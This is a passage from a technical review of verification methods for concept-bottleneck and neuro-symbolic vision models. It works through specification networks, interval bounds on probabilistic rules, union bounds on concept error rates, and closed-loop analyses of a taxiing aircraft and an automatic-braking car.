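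Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embedding and probabilistic models may help, because they did better against the unrestricted attacker (0.724 and 0.635, compared with 1.000 for the ordinary model). The patch test doesn't support this suggestion for the shapes, because both models reacted almost as strongly to an unrelated patch as to a relevant one. On the birds, the probabilistic model hardly reacted to either patch, so there is no evidence that it looks at the relevant part.

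More varied training data seems a better remedy. Concept values varied less between images with the same true concept when the training set contained half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter. For the car, that means collecting photographs of red lights on empty roads and of queues at green lights. Confusing red lights with queues then no longer helps a predictor fit the training data.

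### Showing where the model found a concept

Another approach makes g's evidence visible. The medical model by Fang and colleagues uses an image generator to find the region for each concept. An encoder turns an x-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion into a code from which the generator can redraw the image, and g predicts the concepts from that code. To locate a concept, the program shifts the code by various amounts in the direction that raises or lowers the concept's value, and redraws the image each time. It marks the pixels that change most in each redrawn image, then keeps those marked in at least five of them.

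Concept accuracy didn't fall, but it wasn't high to begin with. The model's average F1 score was 63% on skin lesions, the same as a competitor trained with marked regions, and 39% on chest x-rays, the same as an ordinary bottleneck. The x-ray model classifies a patient as abnormal if it detects at least one of 14 concepts. This is the car's "or" rule with more inputs, so a correct diagnosis is very weak evidence that the model found the right abnormality.

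Fang and colleagues claim that their regions are more precise than those of earlier methods, and support this with example pictures but no localisation score, even though they could have computed one from the regions people marked in the skin dataset. The method also has a weakness that they partly acknowledge. A large shift in the code can change features that usually accompany the concept, so the marked region may include things the concept doesn't name. Small shifts reduce this risk, but the map still shows what the generator redraws when the concept changes, which may not be what g used in the original image.

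### Replacing the missing formula with a network

Proving that a concept output is grounded would require a formula over pixels for a concept such as "contains a red light", and nobody has one. This is the same problem as with Albarghouthi's cat. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) note in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a formula for stop signs would have to cover every position, shape and orientation in which a sign can appear.

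They propose to use a second network in place of the formula. This specification network, here called s, is trained only to recognise stop signs. For the car's red light, the property becomes

for every image x: if s(x) = "yes", then f(g(x)) = "brake".

Every symbol in this statement is now a mathematical object. A program translates both networks into constraints and searches for an image on which s outputs "yes" and the car doesn't brake. If no such image exists, the property is proved. Xie and colleagues built their tool with few changes to Marabou, an existing network verifier.

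They also use a network to describe which images matter. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its training images and usually reproduces unfamiliar ones badly. The verifier can then restrict a property to images that the autoencoder reproduces well, which expresses the operating domain as a formula. Counterexamples for handwritten digits were mostly noise without this restriction but looked like digits with it, which makes them more useful to an engineer trying to repair a network.

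Xie and colleagues tested whether a classifier gives the right class whenever a specification network for that class outputs "yes". For digits, the verification tool found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time. For traffic signs, it proved the property in every case. The experiments were small, with traffic signs of 16 × 16 pixels and, in the recognition test, networks with three hidden layers of at most 12 units.

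The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the property covered all possible inputs, including noise, and two separately trained networks would rarely agree on all of them. The property would hold trivially if s never output "yes". Xie and colleagues suggest that the low resolution explains the result, but they report neither the accuracy of the specification networks nor a check that these networks ever output "yes" for an image.

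### Whether a specification network only moves the problem

The proof assumes, but does not show, that s answers "yes" to every image of a red light. False alarms by s make the property harder to prove but don't endanger the conclusion. If s misses a red light, however, the property does not constrain the car in that scene. The connection between the words "red light" and the scene now depends on s instead of g, but s is also a learned network. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues list this kind of verification among the things that poor grounding undermines.

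Xie and colleagues make a reasonable case that moving the problem is still worthwhile. They recommend training the specification network s on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. Researchers could share specification networks in public repositories, as they share datasets. Regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks that every manufacturer's system has to satisfy.

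The proof also means that the car can fail to brake at a red light only if s misses that light too. If s misses 0.1% of the red lights on some set of roads, the car drives through at most 0.1% of them. A testing body could therefore measure s's miss rate on those roads once, thoroughly, and the same limit would apply there to every car proved to have the property.

Training s on separate data doesn't change this limit, but it makes the test more useful. If s and g learned from the same photographs, they may miss the same red lights, and the proof can succeed even though both are wrong. If s recognises lights that g misses, the verifier finds a counterexample.

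However, a manufacturer could skip the proof and get the same guarantee by running s in the car and braking whenever it outputs "yes". This wouldn't add unnecessary braking compared with a car that passes the proof, because that car already brakes at every false alarm by s. The proof saves only the computation needed to run s on the road. That may matter for a very large specification network, but very large networks are also the hardest to verify.

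### Guarantees relative to a list of concepts

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, use "verify" in another sense. Their system takes concept values from an existing extractor, such as one that uses CLIP, and trains three further networks on them. One, called Merlin, selects a few concepts to help a classifier called Arthur reach the right answer. Another, Morgana, selects concepts that might mislead him. Arthur sees only the selected concepts and may decline to answer. Two numbers summarise the result:

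- completeness is the share of images that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selection;
- soundness is the share on which Morgana's selection fails to produce a wrong answer, because Arthur is right or declines.

Soundness here is a frequency measured against one trained opponent, Morgana, and a better opponent might find selections that Morgana missed. In verification, soundness means that the verifier never certifies a false property.

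This game became much more practical when it used concepts instead of pixels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, completeness was 15.3% for the version that selected pixels and 83.3% for the concept version. The concept version's soundness was 99.99%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, completeness rose from 35.1% with pixels to 67.0% with concepts.

Turan and colleagues also tested whether the game makes a model less dependent on misleading patterns in its training data, such as a colour that happens to go with a class. In their three-class test, using 1% clean examples reduced the gap between their model's accuracy with and without the pattern to 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a nonlinear bottleneck. With no clean examples, their model had the larger gap, at 5.2 points compared with 3.7.

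A theorem from earlier work connects the two measures to how informative Merlin's selections are. For two classes, let ε_c and ε_s be the completeness and soundness errors. The theorem concerns precision, the average probability that another image with the same selected features has the same label. If the classes are equally common and Morgana is as good at searching as Merlin, precision is at least

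1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s).

The number κ measures how far features can be concentrated in a few images of one class but spread over many images of the other. With ε_c = 0.02 and ε_s = 0.001, the guaranteed precision is about 98% if κ = 1 but about 47% if κ = 1,000. Turan and colleagues don't estimate κ in their experiments and describe the theory as a "theoretical lens" rather than a certificate for each dataset.

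Even a high guaranteed precision would apply only to the concept values, not their names. Suppose someone swapped the extractor's labels "red light" and "car in front" after training. Merlin, Morgana and Arthur use only the numbers, so completeness, soundness and κ would stay the same, but every explanation that mentioned either concept would be false.

Turan and colleagues accept this limit. They state that the guarantees hold "relative to the given concept representation", and that the system inherits CLIP's biases when it uses CLIP. They claim that a decision from a few named concepts is easier to examine than one from a pixel mask. That is plausible if a person compares the selected names with the picture, since they can notice when the names include a red light but the picture shows only a parked van.

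## Verifying the predictor and the decision layer together

According to the relocation argument, a proof about f leaves the hard part of the problem in g. A direct answer is to verify g and f together. The composition f(g(x)) is a single function from pixels to an output, so bound propagation can in principle carry bounds on the pixels through g and then f. This requires no assumption about what g's outputs mean, because the property concerns only the final output. Since f is small, including it adds little computation.

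For the car with thresholds, this adds one step to a robustness proof about r: if r = 1 for every image within ε of the photograph x₀, the car brakes for all of them. Rules that operate on probabilities take more work to verify, and *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for them.

### Turning the rules into arithmetic

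Their driving example uses nearly the same rule as the car. Two networks receive the same dashcam image. An object detector outputs probabilities for "red light" and "car in front", and an action selector outputs probabilities for "accelerate" and "brake". There are two constraints:

- if there is a red light or a car in front, brake;
- accelerate exactly when not braking.

The output of the whole system is p, the probability that both constraints hold. The method has four steps:

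1. A program compiles the constraints into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. In this circuit, the branches of an "or" can never be true together, and the parts of an "and" share no variables.
2. Because of this structure, the program can replace each "or" with addition, each "and" with multiplication, and each "not" with subtraction from 1.
3. It attaches the resulting arithmetic circuit to the outputs of the two networks and saves everything as one file in ONNX, the format that most verifiers accept.
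4. A verifier starts from the range of each pixel and propagates limits through the networks and the circuit to p.

For the two constraints, the circuit computes

p = (1 − car)(1 − red) × accelerate + brake.

The constraints hold if the system brakes, whatever the detector outputs, or if it accelerates and neither a red light nor a car is present. With red = 0.6, car = 0.8, accelerate = 0.3 and brake = 0.7, p is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724. This formula assumes that "accelerate" and "brake" are the two outcomes of one choice, so their probabilities add to 1. The last layer of the action selector guarantees this. If the two were independent events, the system could do both or neither, and the same numbers would give 0.497.

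### Bounding the result

Suppose that for all images near some photograph, the limits on the networks' outputs are

- red between 0.3 and 0.4;
- car between 0.1 and 0.2;
- brake between 0.6 and 0.9;
- accelerate between 0.1 and 0.4.

Interval arithmetic bounds one operation at a time. The product (1 − car)(1 − red) lies between 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Multiplying by "accelerate" gives a range of 0.048 to 0.252, and adding "brake" gives 0.648 to 1.152.

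No probability can be 1.152. The range is too wide because the calculation combines the lowest value of "accelerate" with the lowest value of "brake", although one rises when the other falls. With q = (1 − car)(1 − red) and accelerate = 1 − brake, the formula becomes p = q + (1 − q) × brake. This increases with both q and "brake", so the exact range of p is 0.792 to 0.963.

Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if p stays above 0.5, which both calculations prove in the worked example. But p can be above 0.5 while the system breaks the rule. If red = 0.6, car = 0.1 and accelerate = 0.6, the detector reports a red light and the likelier action is to accelerate, yet p = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.616. A threshold of 0.75 would exclude such cases, because when "accelerate" and "red or car" each have a probability of at least 0.5, the probability of a violation is at least 0.25 and p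 is at most 0.75. In the worked example, only the tighter calculation proves that p stays above 0.75.

### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

When the other variables are fixed, p is linear in each variable, so its highest and lowest values over a box occur at corners, where every variable is at one end of its range. With n variables there are 2ⁿ corners, over a million for n = 20, and each one requires a value of p. Computing the probability of a logical formula from scratch is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

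Manginas and colleagues conclude that exact propagation through uncompiled rules is NP^#P-hard. NP^#P is the class of problems whose "yes" answers one could check quickly with a device that instantly answers counting questions. They argue this informally, by showing that the obvious method is slow. A full proof would have to translate every problem in the class into this one. Compiling the rules does the counting work once, in advance, but the search over corners must still be done for each image.

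The search is unnecessary for some rules. In the driving example, p never rises when "red" or "car" rises and never falls when "brake" rises, so the worst corner is known in advance. This is not true of addition, where whether a higher probability for "3" makes a sum of 7 more likely depends on the probabilities for the other digit.

### What the method verified

Manginas and colleagues first tested the method on adding handwritten digits. One network, with 98% accuracy, recognises each digit, and the circuit computes the probability of each sum. They compared interval bounds throughout with a hybrid that computes exact bounds for the rules but still uses intervals inside the network. These are the shares of test cases verified when each pixel could change by up to 0.001:

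| Digits added | Intervals throughout | Exact bounds for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

Most of the decline comes from the larger number of digits, not from loose bounds on the rules. If 90.60% of pairs pass, a single digit passes about 95.2% of the time, and five independent digits would all pass about 78.1% of the time, which is almost exactly the hybrid's figure. Approximating the rules accounts for only the remaining 1.6 percentage points.

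The approximation saves a lot of time. With pixel changes of up to 0.01 and five or six digits, the hybrid did not finish any case in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. Marabou, the verifier that Xie and colleagues built on, could not process the combined system because it does not support some of its operations. Verifying the digit network alone took Marabou an average of 314 seconds per image.

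The driving test used frames from 22 dashcam videos. Each frame had 240 × 320 pixels in three colour channels, or 230,400 input values. The detector and the action selector were six-layer networks with accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%.

| Largest change to a pixel | Frames verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

Each frame took about 0.09 seconds. The circuit here is tiny, so nearly all the computing time and excess width come from the networks, and exact bounds for the rules gave almost the same results.

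These changes are very small. The paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values, but if they run from 0 to 1, one brightness level of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A change of 0.0001 is then about a fortieth of a level, and a change of 0.001 is about a quarter. On the other usual scales, the changes would be an even smaller fraction of a level. An attacker who edits a stored 8-bit image can't make a change as small as any in the table.

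The 0% in the last row may reflect loose bounds rather than failures of the networks. Interval bounds are the loosest kind in common use, and they can be inconclusive even for a network whose output barely changes. Only a counterexample or a tighter verifier could show whether the networks fail there.

### What the driving constraint checks

The action selector takes the image rather than the detector's concepts as input, so this system isn't a concept bottleneck. The constraint tests whether the detector and the action selector agree. Suppose both miss a red light, with red = 0.05, car = 0.05 and accelerate = 0.95. Then p = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 0.91, so the constraint is comfortably satisfied even though the car runs the light.

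The choice of frames also made agreement easier. Manginas and colleagues kept only frames in which the recorded vehicle obeyed the constraints, either moving with no red light or stopped car ahead, or standing still with one ahead. They therefore excluded frames in which the vehicle had stopped for another reason or was passing a red light meant for another lane.

In a true bottleneck, f computes the action from the concepts, so a correct f satisfies the constraint for every image, and verifying the constraint jointly adds nothing. Joint verification is useful for checking that the car keeps braking, but the intervals above, which are enough to prove the constraint, are not enough to prove that it does. If f brakes when the probability of "red or car" is above 0.5, the car may or may not brake, because that probability is 1 − q, which ranges from 0.37 to 0.52.

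### Whether rules can make a system more robust

Apart from being easy to attach to a network, rules might also correct its mistakes. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, studied systems in which several networks, called sensors, each output a probability and a reasoning component combines them. Their guarantee has two parts:

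- if the image changes by at most C_I, each sensor's probability changes by at most C_S;
- if each sensor's probability changes by at most C_S, the final output changes by at most C_E.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning with an assumption about numbers, which a program can check.

In their example, one sensor detects cats and another detects animals, and the two are linked by the rule that every cat is an animal. An attacker who makes the first sensor report a cat must also fool the second, or the rule will lower the probability of "cat". On pictures of primates, with rules taken from the hierarchy of species, certified robustness exceeded 50% even when half of the sensors were attacked with image changes of length up to 0.5.

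We can't assume that half of the concepts in a concept bottleneck are safe, because they usually all come from one network and a change to the photograph can affect every output at once. Yang and colleagues also report almost 100% certified robustness on a stock news task with every sensor under attack, but they limited how much the sensors' confidence could change. Verifying the whole system would also require proof that no small change to the input could move the confidence beyond that limit.

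Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, use a main classifier, several "knowledge models" for concepts such as "octagonal", and weighted rules compiled into circuits. Suppose an attacker makes the main classifier give a speed-limit sign a 0.9 probability of being a stop sign, while the octagon model correctly outputs 0. With a rule of weight w that every stop sign is octagonal, the corrected probability is

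0.9 / (0.1 × e^w + 0.9).

For w = 3 this is about 0.31, so the system no longer reports a stop sign.

The same arithmetic can help an attacker. If the picture shows a real stop sign and the attacker fools only the octagon model, the inputs to the formula are again 0.9 and 0, and confidence in the correct answer drops from 0.9 to 0.31. The rule shows that the two models disagree, but not which one is wrong. Kang and colleagues prove that their method beats a single model only if the knowledge models are useful enough. They also include rules in the other direction, such as one saying that a sign with the word "stop" on it is a stop sign. These rules can restore a detection that the first rule would suppress.

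Their certificate concerns conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one, provided that new images resemble those used for calibration. The guarantee is therefore about a rate across many images, unlike a proof about one image. To make it hold under attack, they bound each model's probabilities with randomized smoothing, the voting method that Zhang and colleagues applied to bottlenecks, and carry the bounds through the circuit. On traffic signs and two other image datasets, they report significantly higher certified coverage than earlier methods.

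*CARE* (2022) also reports significantly higher certified robustness than earlier certified defences. One of its tasks is reading words, where the known words determine which letters can appear in which positions. This task is nearly ideal for correcting errors, because few strings of letters are words. *CARE* approximates the reasoning step to save time. Kang and colleagues point out that such approximations introduce their own errors, which is one reason they use exact circuits.

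The braking rule doesn't help in this way. A missed red light leaves r = 0 and k = 0, which is consistent with an empty road. To catch the error, engineers would have to add concepts that usually accompany a red light, such as moving cross traffic, and predict them from evidence that the same attack doesn't alter.

### Training the concept predictor to be provable

Certified training addresses the looseness inside the network. It computes limits on the outputs for all images within ε of each training image and penalises the worst case those limits allow. For example, it would raise the lowest red-light score the limits allow for a photograph with a red light, and reduce the highest for a photograph without one. The network learns weights that keep its outputs stable and make that stability easy to prove.

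The procedure does not depend on whether the outputs are classes or concepts, so it could be applied to a bottleneck with annotated concepts. Sinha and colleagues used adversarial training, which provides no certificate. Manginas and colleagues name certified training as future work and expect it to substantially increase the size of the changes they can verify.

Results for ordinary classifiers support this, but they also show lower accuracy when larger changes are allowed. The best small-photograph network in the 2026 verification competition had a verified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255, about 78 times 0.0001. For changes of up to 8/255, Ladner and colleagues report 57.2% ordinary accuracy and 35.5% verified accuracy. At 2/255, a wider network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered verified accuracy to 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of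 images, more than twice as many as with the narrower network.

A bottleneck with many concepts doesn't need a proof for each one. Suppose that f is linear, and the verifier has shown that each concept value ĉ_j stays between l_j and u_j. Species a is certain to beat species b if the difference between their constant terms, plus

the sum over j of the smaller of (w_aj − w_bj) × l_j and (w_aj − w_bj) × u_j,

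is positive. Concepts to which f gives similar weights for both species can vary freely without spoiling the proof. The test is cautious because it lets all the concepts take their worst values together, which may not happen in any one image. Propagating bounds through g and f jointly can recover some of what this loses, if the method keeps track of how the concepts depend on the pixels.

### Searching for broken rules

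When a proof is out of reach, a counterexample can still be useful. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose to search for small image changes that break a rule about concepts, such as

red and octagonal → stop sign.

The method starts with an ordinary trained network and attaches a linear classifier for each concept to one of its hidden layers. Fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to values between 0 and 1, turns the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign into a function with gradients. Standard attack methods can then search for an image that breaks the rule, meaning one in which "red" and "octagonal" are still detected but "stop sign" no longer is.

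Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that every output that counts as a success would also count as one in an ordinary attack on "stop sign", which follows directly from the extra conditions. The result doesn't show that the search is faster, since a smaller set of successful outputs can also be harder to reach. They present the practical benefits, including more efficient retraining on the examples found, as hypotheses and report no experiments.

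If a bottleneck's f provably follows the rule for every value it can receive, this search will find nothing. The search is more useful for models with soft concepts or a bypass around them, where such a proof often fails. The extra conditions also exclude the most important attack for the car, which makes g miss the red light, because that attack breaks no rule.

### What verifiers can handle now

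The competition gives a better idea of current limits than a single parameter count. These are results for α,β-CROWN, the winner, on some of the image networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
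| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Several of these sets exclude problems that a simple method could already prove, so the shares understate performance on typical images from the same networks. The transformer set also excludes images for which an attack had succeeded. A different tool reported proofs of all 200 properties in this set, but the set's designers warn that it has so few counterexamples that it can hardly expose an unsound verifier.

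The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, by far the largest network, though some of these concern only one pixel. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved, because the operations in a transformer are harder to bound. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are nearly all restricted to +1 and −1. Most of their problems turned out to have counterexamples, even though the allowed changes are only 1 to 15, presumably in brightness levels, and two of the three networks recognise over 95% of German signs correctly.

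The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same structure as ResNet-18, which Koh and colleagues used as g for the knee x-rays, but it takes photographs of only 32 × 32 pixels. Inception-v3, their g for the birds, normally takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, or about 268,000 values. Verifiers can already run on inputs of that size, as the dashcam test shows, but useful answers are much harder to get for changes that a person or a camera would notice.

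Some benchmarks replace the box around an image with a set that has a physical meaning. One covers movements of an indoor camera, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems. A typical movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, according to the benchmark's description, so even these proofs support few conclusions about a camera on a moving car.

The tools are becoming better suited to joint verification. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the standard specification language can express properties that involve several networks at once, which the old version couldn't. A power-grid benchmark already uses a construction like that of Manginas and colleagues, attaching the calculation of constraint violations to the network that predicts the grid's settings. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the benchmark's 69 problems.

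### What a joint proof secures

For a bottleneck car, joint verification can prove that the car brakes for every image within ε of x₀. The proof depends on g's weights, so replacing them with random ones would almost certainly make it fail, but would not affect a check of f alone. If a person has confirmed that x₀ shows a red light, and ε is too small to remove the light, the proof also shows that braking is right for all of those images. To this extent, joint verification answers the relocation argument, because the proof covers g as well as f.

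But the connection to the scene comes from the person's label, and it holds only for that one set. The formula for p gives the same value when "red" and "car" are swapped, so a detector with those two labels swapped would pass on the same 82.64% of frames at 0.0001.

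## Measured error rates and run-time checks in place of a proof

A joint proof covers only the images around one labelled photograph. To cover red lights in general, engineers can measure how often g errs instead of proving it correct. The second line of the assume-guarantee rule requires g to satisfy the assumption for every image in the operating domain, but the statistical version requires only that g rarely violates it on images drawn at random from that domain. The proof about f stays the same, but the conclusion now holds only with high probability.

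### Adding up the error rates

Suppose that engineers have proved that f's output is safe whenever certain concepts are right. An unsafe output then requires at least one of those concepts to be wrong. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(unsafe output) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m,

where m is the number of these concepts and p_j is the probability that g gets concept j wrong on a random image. This inequality is known as the union bound, and it holds whether or not the errors are independent.

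For the car, an unsafe output means driving on when there is a red light or a car in front. Since f drives on only at (0, 0), this can happen only if g misses something that is there:

P(unsafe output) ≤ P(red light present and r = 0) + P(car present and k = 0).

Suppose that 10% of images show a red light and g misses 1% of them, and that 30% show a car in front and g misses 0.5% of them. The bound is then 0.1% + 0.15% = 0.25% of all images. False alarms don't affect this bound, so it would stay the same even if g reported a red light on every fifth empty road. The requirement that the car doesn't brake on an empty road, however, depends only on false alarms. The proof about f therefore lets an engineer work out which of g's errors to count for each requirement.

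An engineer could also ignore the concepts and directly measure how often the car drives on when it should brake. This needs no proof, and the true rate is never higher than the sum. It can be lower, because when there is both a red light and another car, the car drives on only if g misses both.

The separate rates are still useful, because they remain valid on the same roads when f changes. If engineers reprogram an ambulance to ignore red lights, they can prove the new rule, drop the red-light term and keep the measured rate for cars. They can also measure each rate on a different dataset, which helps when no single dataset has labels for every concept.

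### Many concepts

The union bound weakens quickly when a requirement depends on many concepts. Suppose that each of the 112 bird concepts is 99% accurate and, for illustration, that the errors are independent. The probability that all 112 are right is then 0.99¹¹², or about 32%. The union bound on the chance of at least one error is 112%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. At 99.9% accuracy, the probability that all 112 are right rises to about 89%, and the bound is 11.2%, close to the exact 10.6%.

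Real errors are probably far from independent. If errors were independent and occurred at about the 3.2% rate of Koh and colleagues' bird models, all 112 concepts would be right on only 2.6% of photographs. Havasi and colleagues' sequential model, which has a similar design, got all 112 right on 46.1%, probably because a predictor that mistakes the species gets many attributes wrong at once and otherwise gets nearly all of them right. Depending on how the errors cluster, the chance of at least one error can range from the highest error rate of any single concept to the sum of all the concepts' error rates.

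### What a clean test supports

Engineers can only estimate the true rates from tests. If g misses red lights with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. With no misses in 3,000 independent samples, the upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 0.1%.

A miss rate of 0.1% may be too high for a car. If g has one chance to detect each red light and the car meets ten red lights a day, g would miss three or four a year. To support a claimed rate of one in a million, g would have to detect about three million red lights without a miss.

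With many concepts, the limit on the overall error rate depends heavily on how the test is designed. Suppose engineers test each of 112 concepts on its own set of 3,000 images and find no errors. To be 95% confident in all 112 limits together, they have to divide the remaining 5% among them. Each limit then rises to about 0.26%, and the limits add up to 29%. If they instead label all 112 concepts on the same 3,000 images and g gets everything right, the limit on the share of images with at least one wrong concept is 0.1%.

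The samples also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, possibly all at one junction. In that case they show the same traffic light in the same weather, so they give much less evidence about the error rate than frames of 3,000 separate red lights.

### Errors in a feedback loop

A moving vehicle can often recover from one misread image when the next arrives. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated the effect of repeated errors on an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The controller steers using only these two estimates, so the design resembles a concept bottleneck inside a feedback loop.

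They divided the distance into five classes and the heading into three, then replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. For each true state, the table gives the chance of each estimate, based on TaxiNet's results on 11,108 labelled images. For example, of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right. PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities over all possible runs of such a model, then computed the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. The calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds, because the size of the table doesn't depend on the size of the network.

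The union bound would be useless here, because when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, at least one of the two estimates is wrong 43% of the time. But one mistake isn't enough to make the aircraft turn too far. Typically, TaxiNet first wrongly estimates that the aircraft is pointing left, so the controller turns it right, and TaxiNet then has to make the same mistake again for the controller to turn it further right. With the published probabilities, the chance of turning too far within two steps is only about 1%.

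This figure depends on treating each error as independent of earlier ones, but low sun could easily cause the same mistake twice. If the first turn command were always repeated, the chance would be about 39%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the distribution of images never changes and that their test images are independent samples from it. They call relaxing these assumptions an important task for future research.

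They also computed confidence intervals for the results, but the calculation got no further than four steps in two hours. It left out mistakes that never occurred in the data, such as reading an aircraft that points left as pointing right. TaxiNet made this mistake on none of 2,101 images, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.14%. The omission matters because if TaxiNet makes this mistake and also places the aircraft on the centre line, the controller turns the aircraft further left, beyond the permitted angle.

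### Bright and dark conditions

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) address changing light in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones and found that its accuracy for heading was 91.25% on the first group and 53.87% on the second. They therefore made a separate probability table for each condition and assumed that the light stays the same for 20 steps at a time. These are the worst-case chances of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, if the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

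| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Light drawn afresh at each step | Light drawn afresh at each step | 30.7% |

The last row is for a single table covering all the images. That table overstates the risk about tenfold in good light and greatly understates it in the dark.

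The method models one cause of correlated errors, since it now makes bad light last for 20 steps. Within those steps, the model still draws each error independently, so it doesn't represent a dirty lens that causes the same mistake in every frame.

Watson and colleagues also give a bound for when nobody knows the order of the conditions. Suppose that every 20-step stretch has a failure probability of at most ε from any permitted starting distribution, and that aircraft which don't fail end in a permitted distribution again. Then k stretches fail with probability at most

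1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright light they could prove this with ε = 1%, which gives 18% for 20 stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark they needed ε = 30.6%, which gives 52% for two stretches. They warn that their models are simplified and that readers should take the probabilities "with a grain of salt". The approach also needs an expert to list the conditions and someone to collect images for each, so it provides no guarantee for a condition missing from the list, such as snow.

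### Intervals for automatic braking

A table of single estimated rates is too optimistic if the true rates are worse than the estimates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* replaces each rate with an interval. Its case study is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle and brakes when YOLO11, an object detector, reports it. The chance of detection depends on the distance, and the method has three steps:

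1. Divide the distance into ranges.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each range. With 20 ranges and 95% overall confidence, each interval needs 99.75% confidence, again by the union bound.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the range, which a fitted curve estimates.

PRISM then finds the lowest and highest chance of avoiding a collision for any rates within the intervals.

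The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built the model from 181,000 images collected during 500 approaches at 6 metres per second. In a further 500 runs, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, and it crashed in 330 of them. The model's interval for the chance of a safe stop was consistent with this result for every width of distance range they tried, while a model with single estimated rates was not consistent with it for any width. The method therefore guarantees a cautious estimate of the chance of a safe stop, and here that estimate was correct for a braking system that fails about two-thirds of the time.

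The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve doesn't understate how much the detection rate varies within a range, which nobody has proved. The data are also less independent than the formula for the intervals requires, because with ranges of 5 metres, each approach contributes roughly nine consecutive images of the same car to each range. The model also draws each detection independently once the distance is known. The only obstacle in the data was a red Toyota Prius.

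### Testing the model in a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking whether such an interval model still applies in a new environment. It starts with intervals from one environment and a safety proof that holds for every set of error rates within them. Engineers collect labelled data in the new environment. For each state, a program uses these data to compute a probability distribution over the new error rates, draws many samples from it, and counts how many fall within the old intervals. If 90% do, the engineers can be 90% confident that the model covers that state. The check uses recorded data and is done before deployment, so it doesn't detect changes that occur while a car is driving, such as sudden fog.

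The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent that steers towards a target whose position it can only estimate. On four datasets from the original environment, the reported confidence was between 65% and 78%. On ten datasets with a large constant error added to the estimates, it was 0%, and the agent reached its target in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. The confidence values separate the two groups of datasets perfectly, but the comparison left out smaller shifts, where an engineer would most need the answer, because the researchers couldn't determine whether the model still covered them.

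The reported confidence is also the median over all states, so up to half of the states could have much lower confidence, and these could include the dangerous ones. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data make the minimum very low, but a guarantee for the whole system requires the new rates to lie within the intervals in every state at once.

Wider intervals are more likely to include the new environment's rates, but they also allow worse rates, which lowers the chance of safety that PRISM can prove. The guarantee doesn't cover errors that persist from frame to frame for reasons other than the state, because in this model, as in the others, the chance of each estimate depends only on the state.

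### Checks while the system runs

A run-time check can reject some images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet that link patterns of neuron activity to large errors. When an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards the image and takes another. The system aborts after a set number of rejections in a row.

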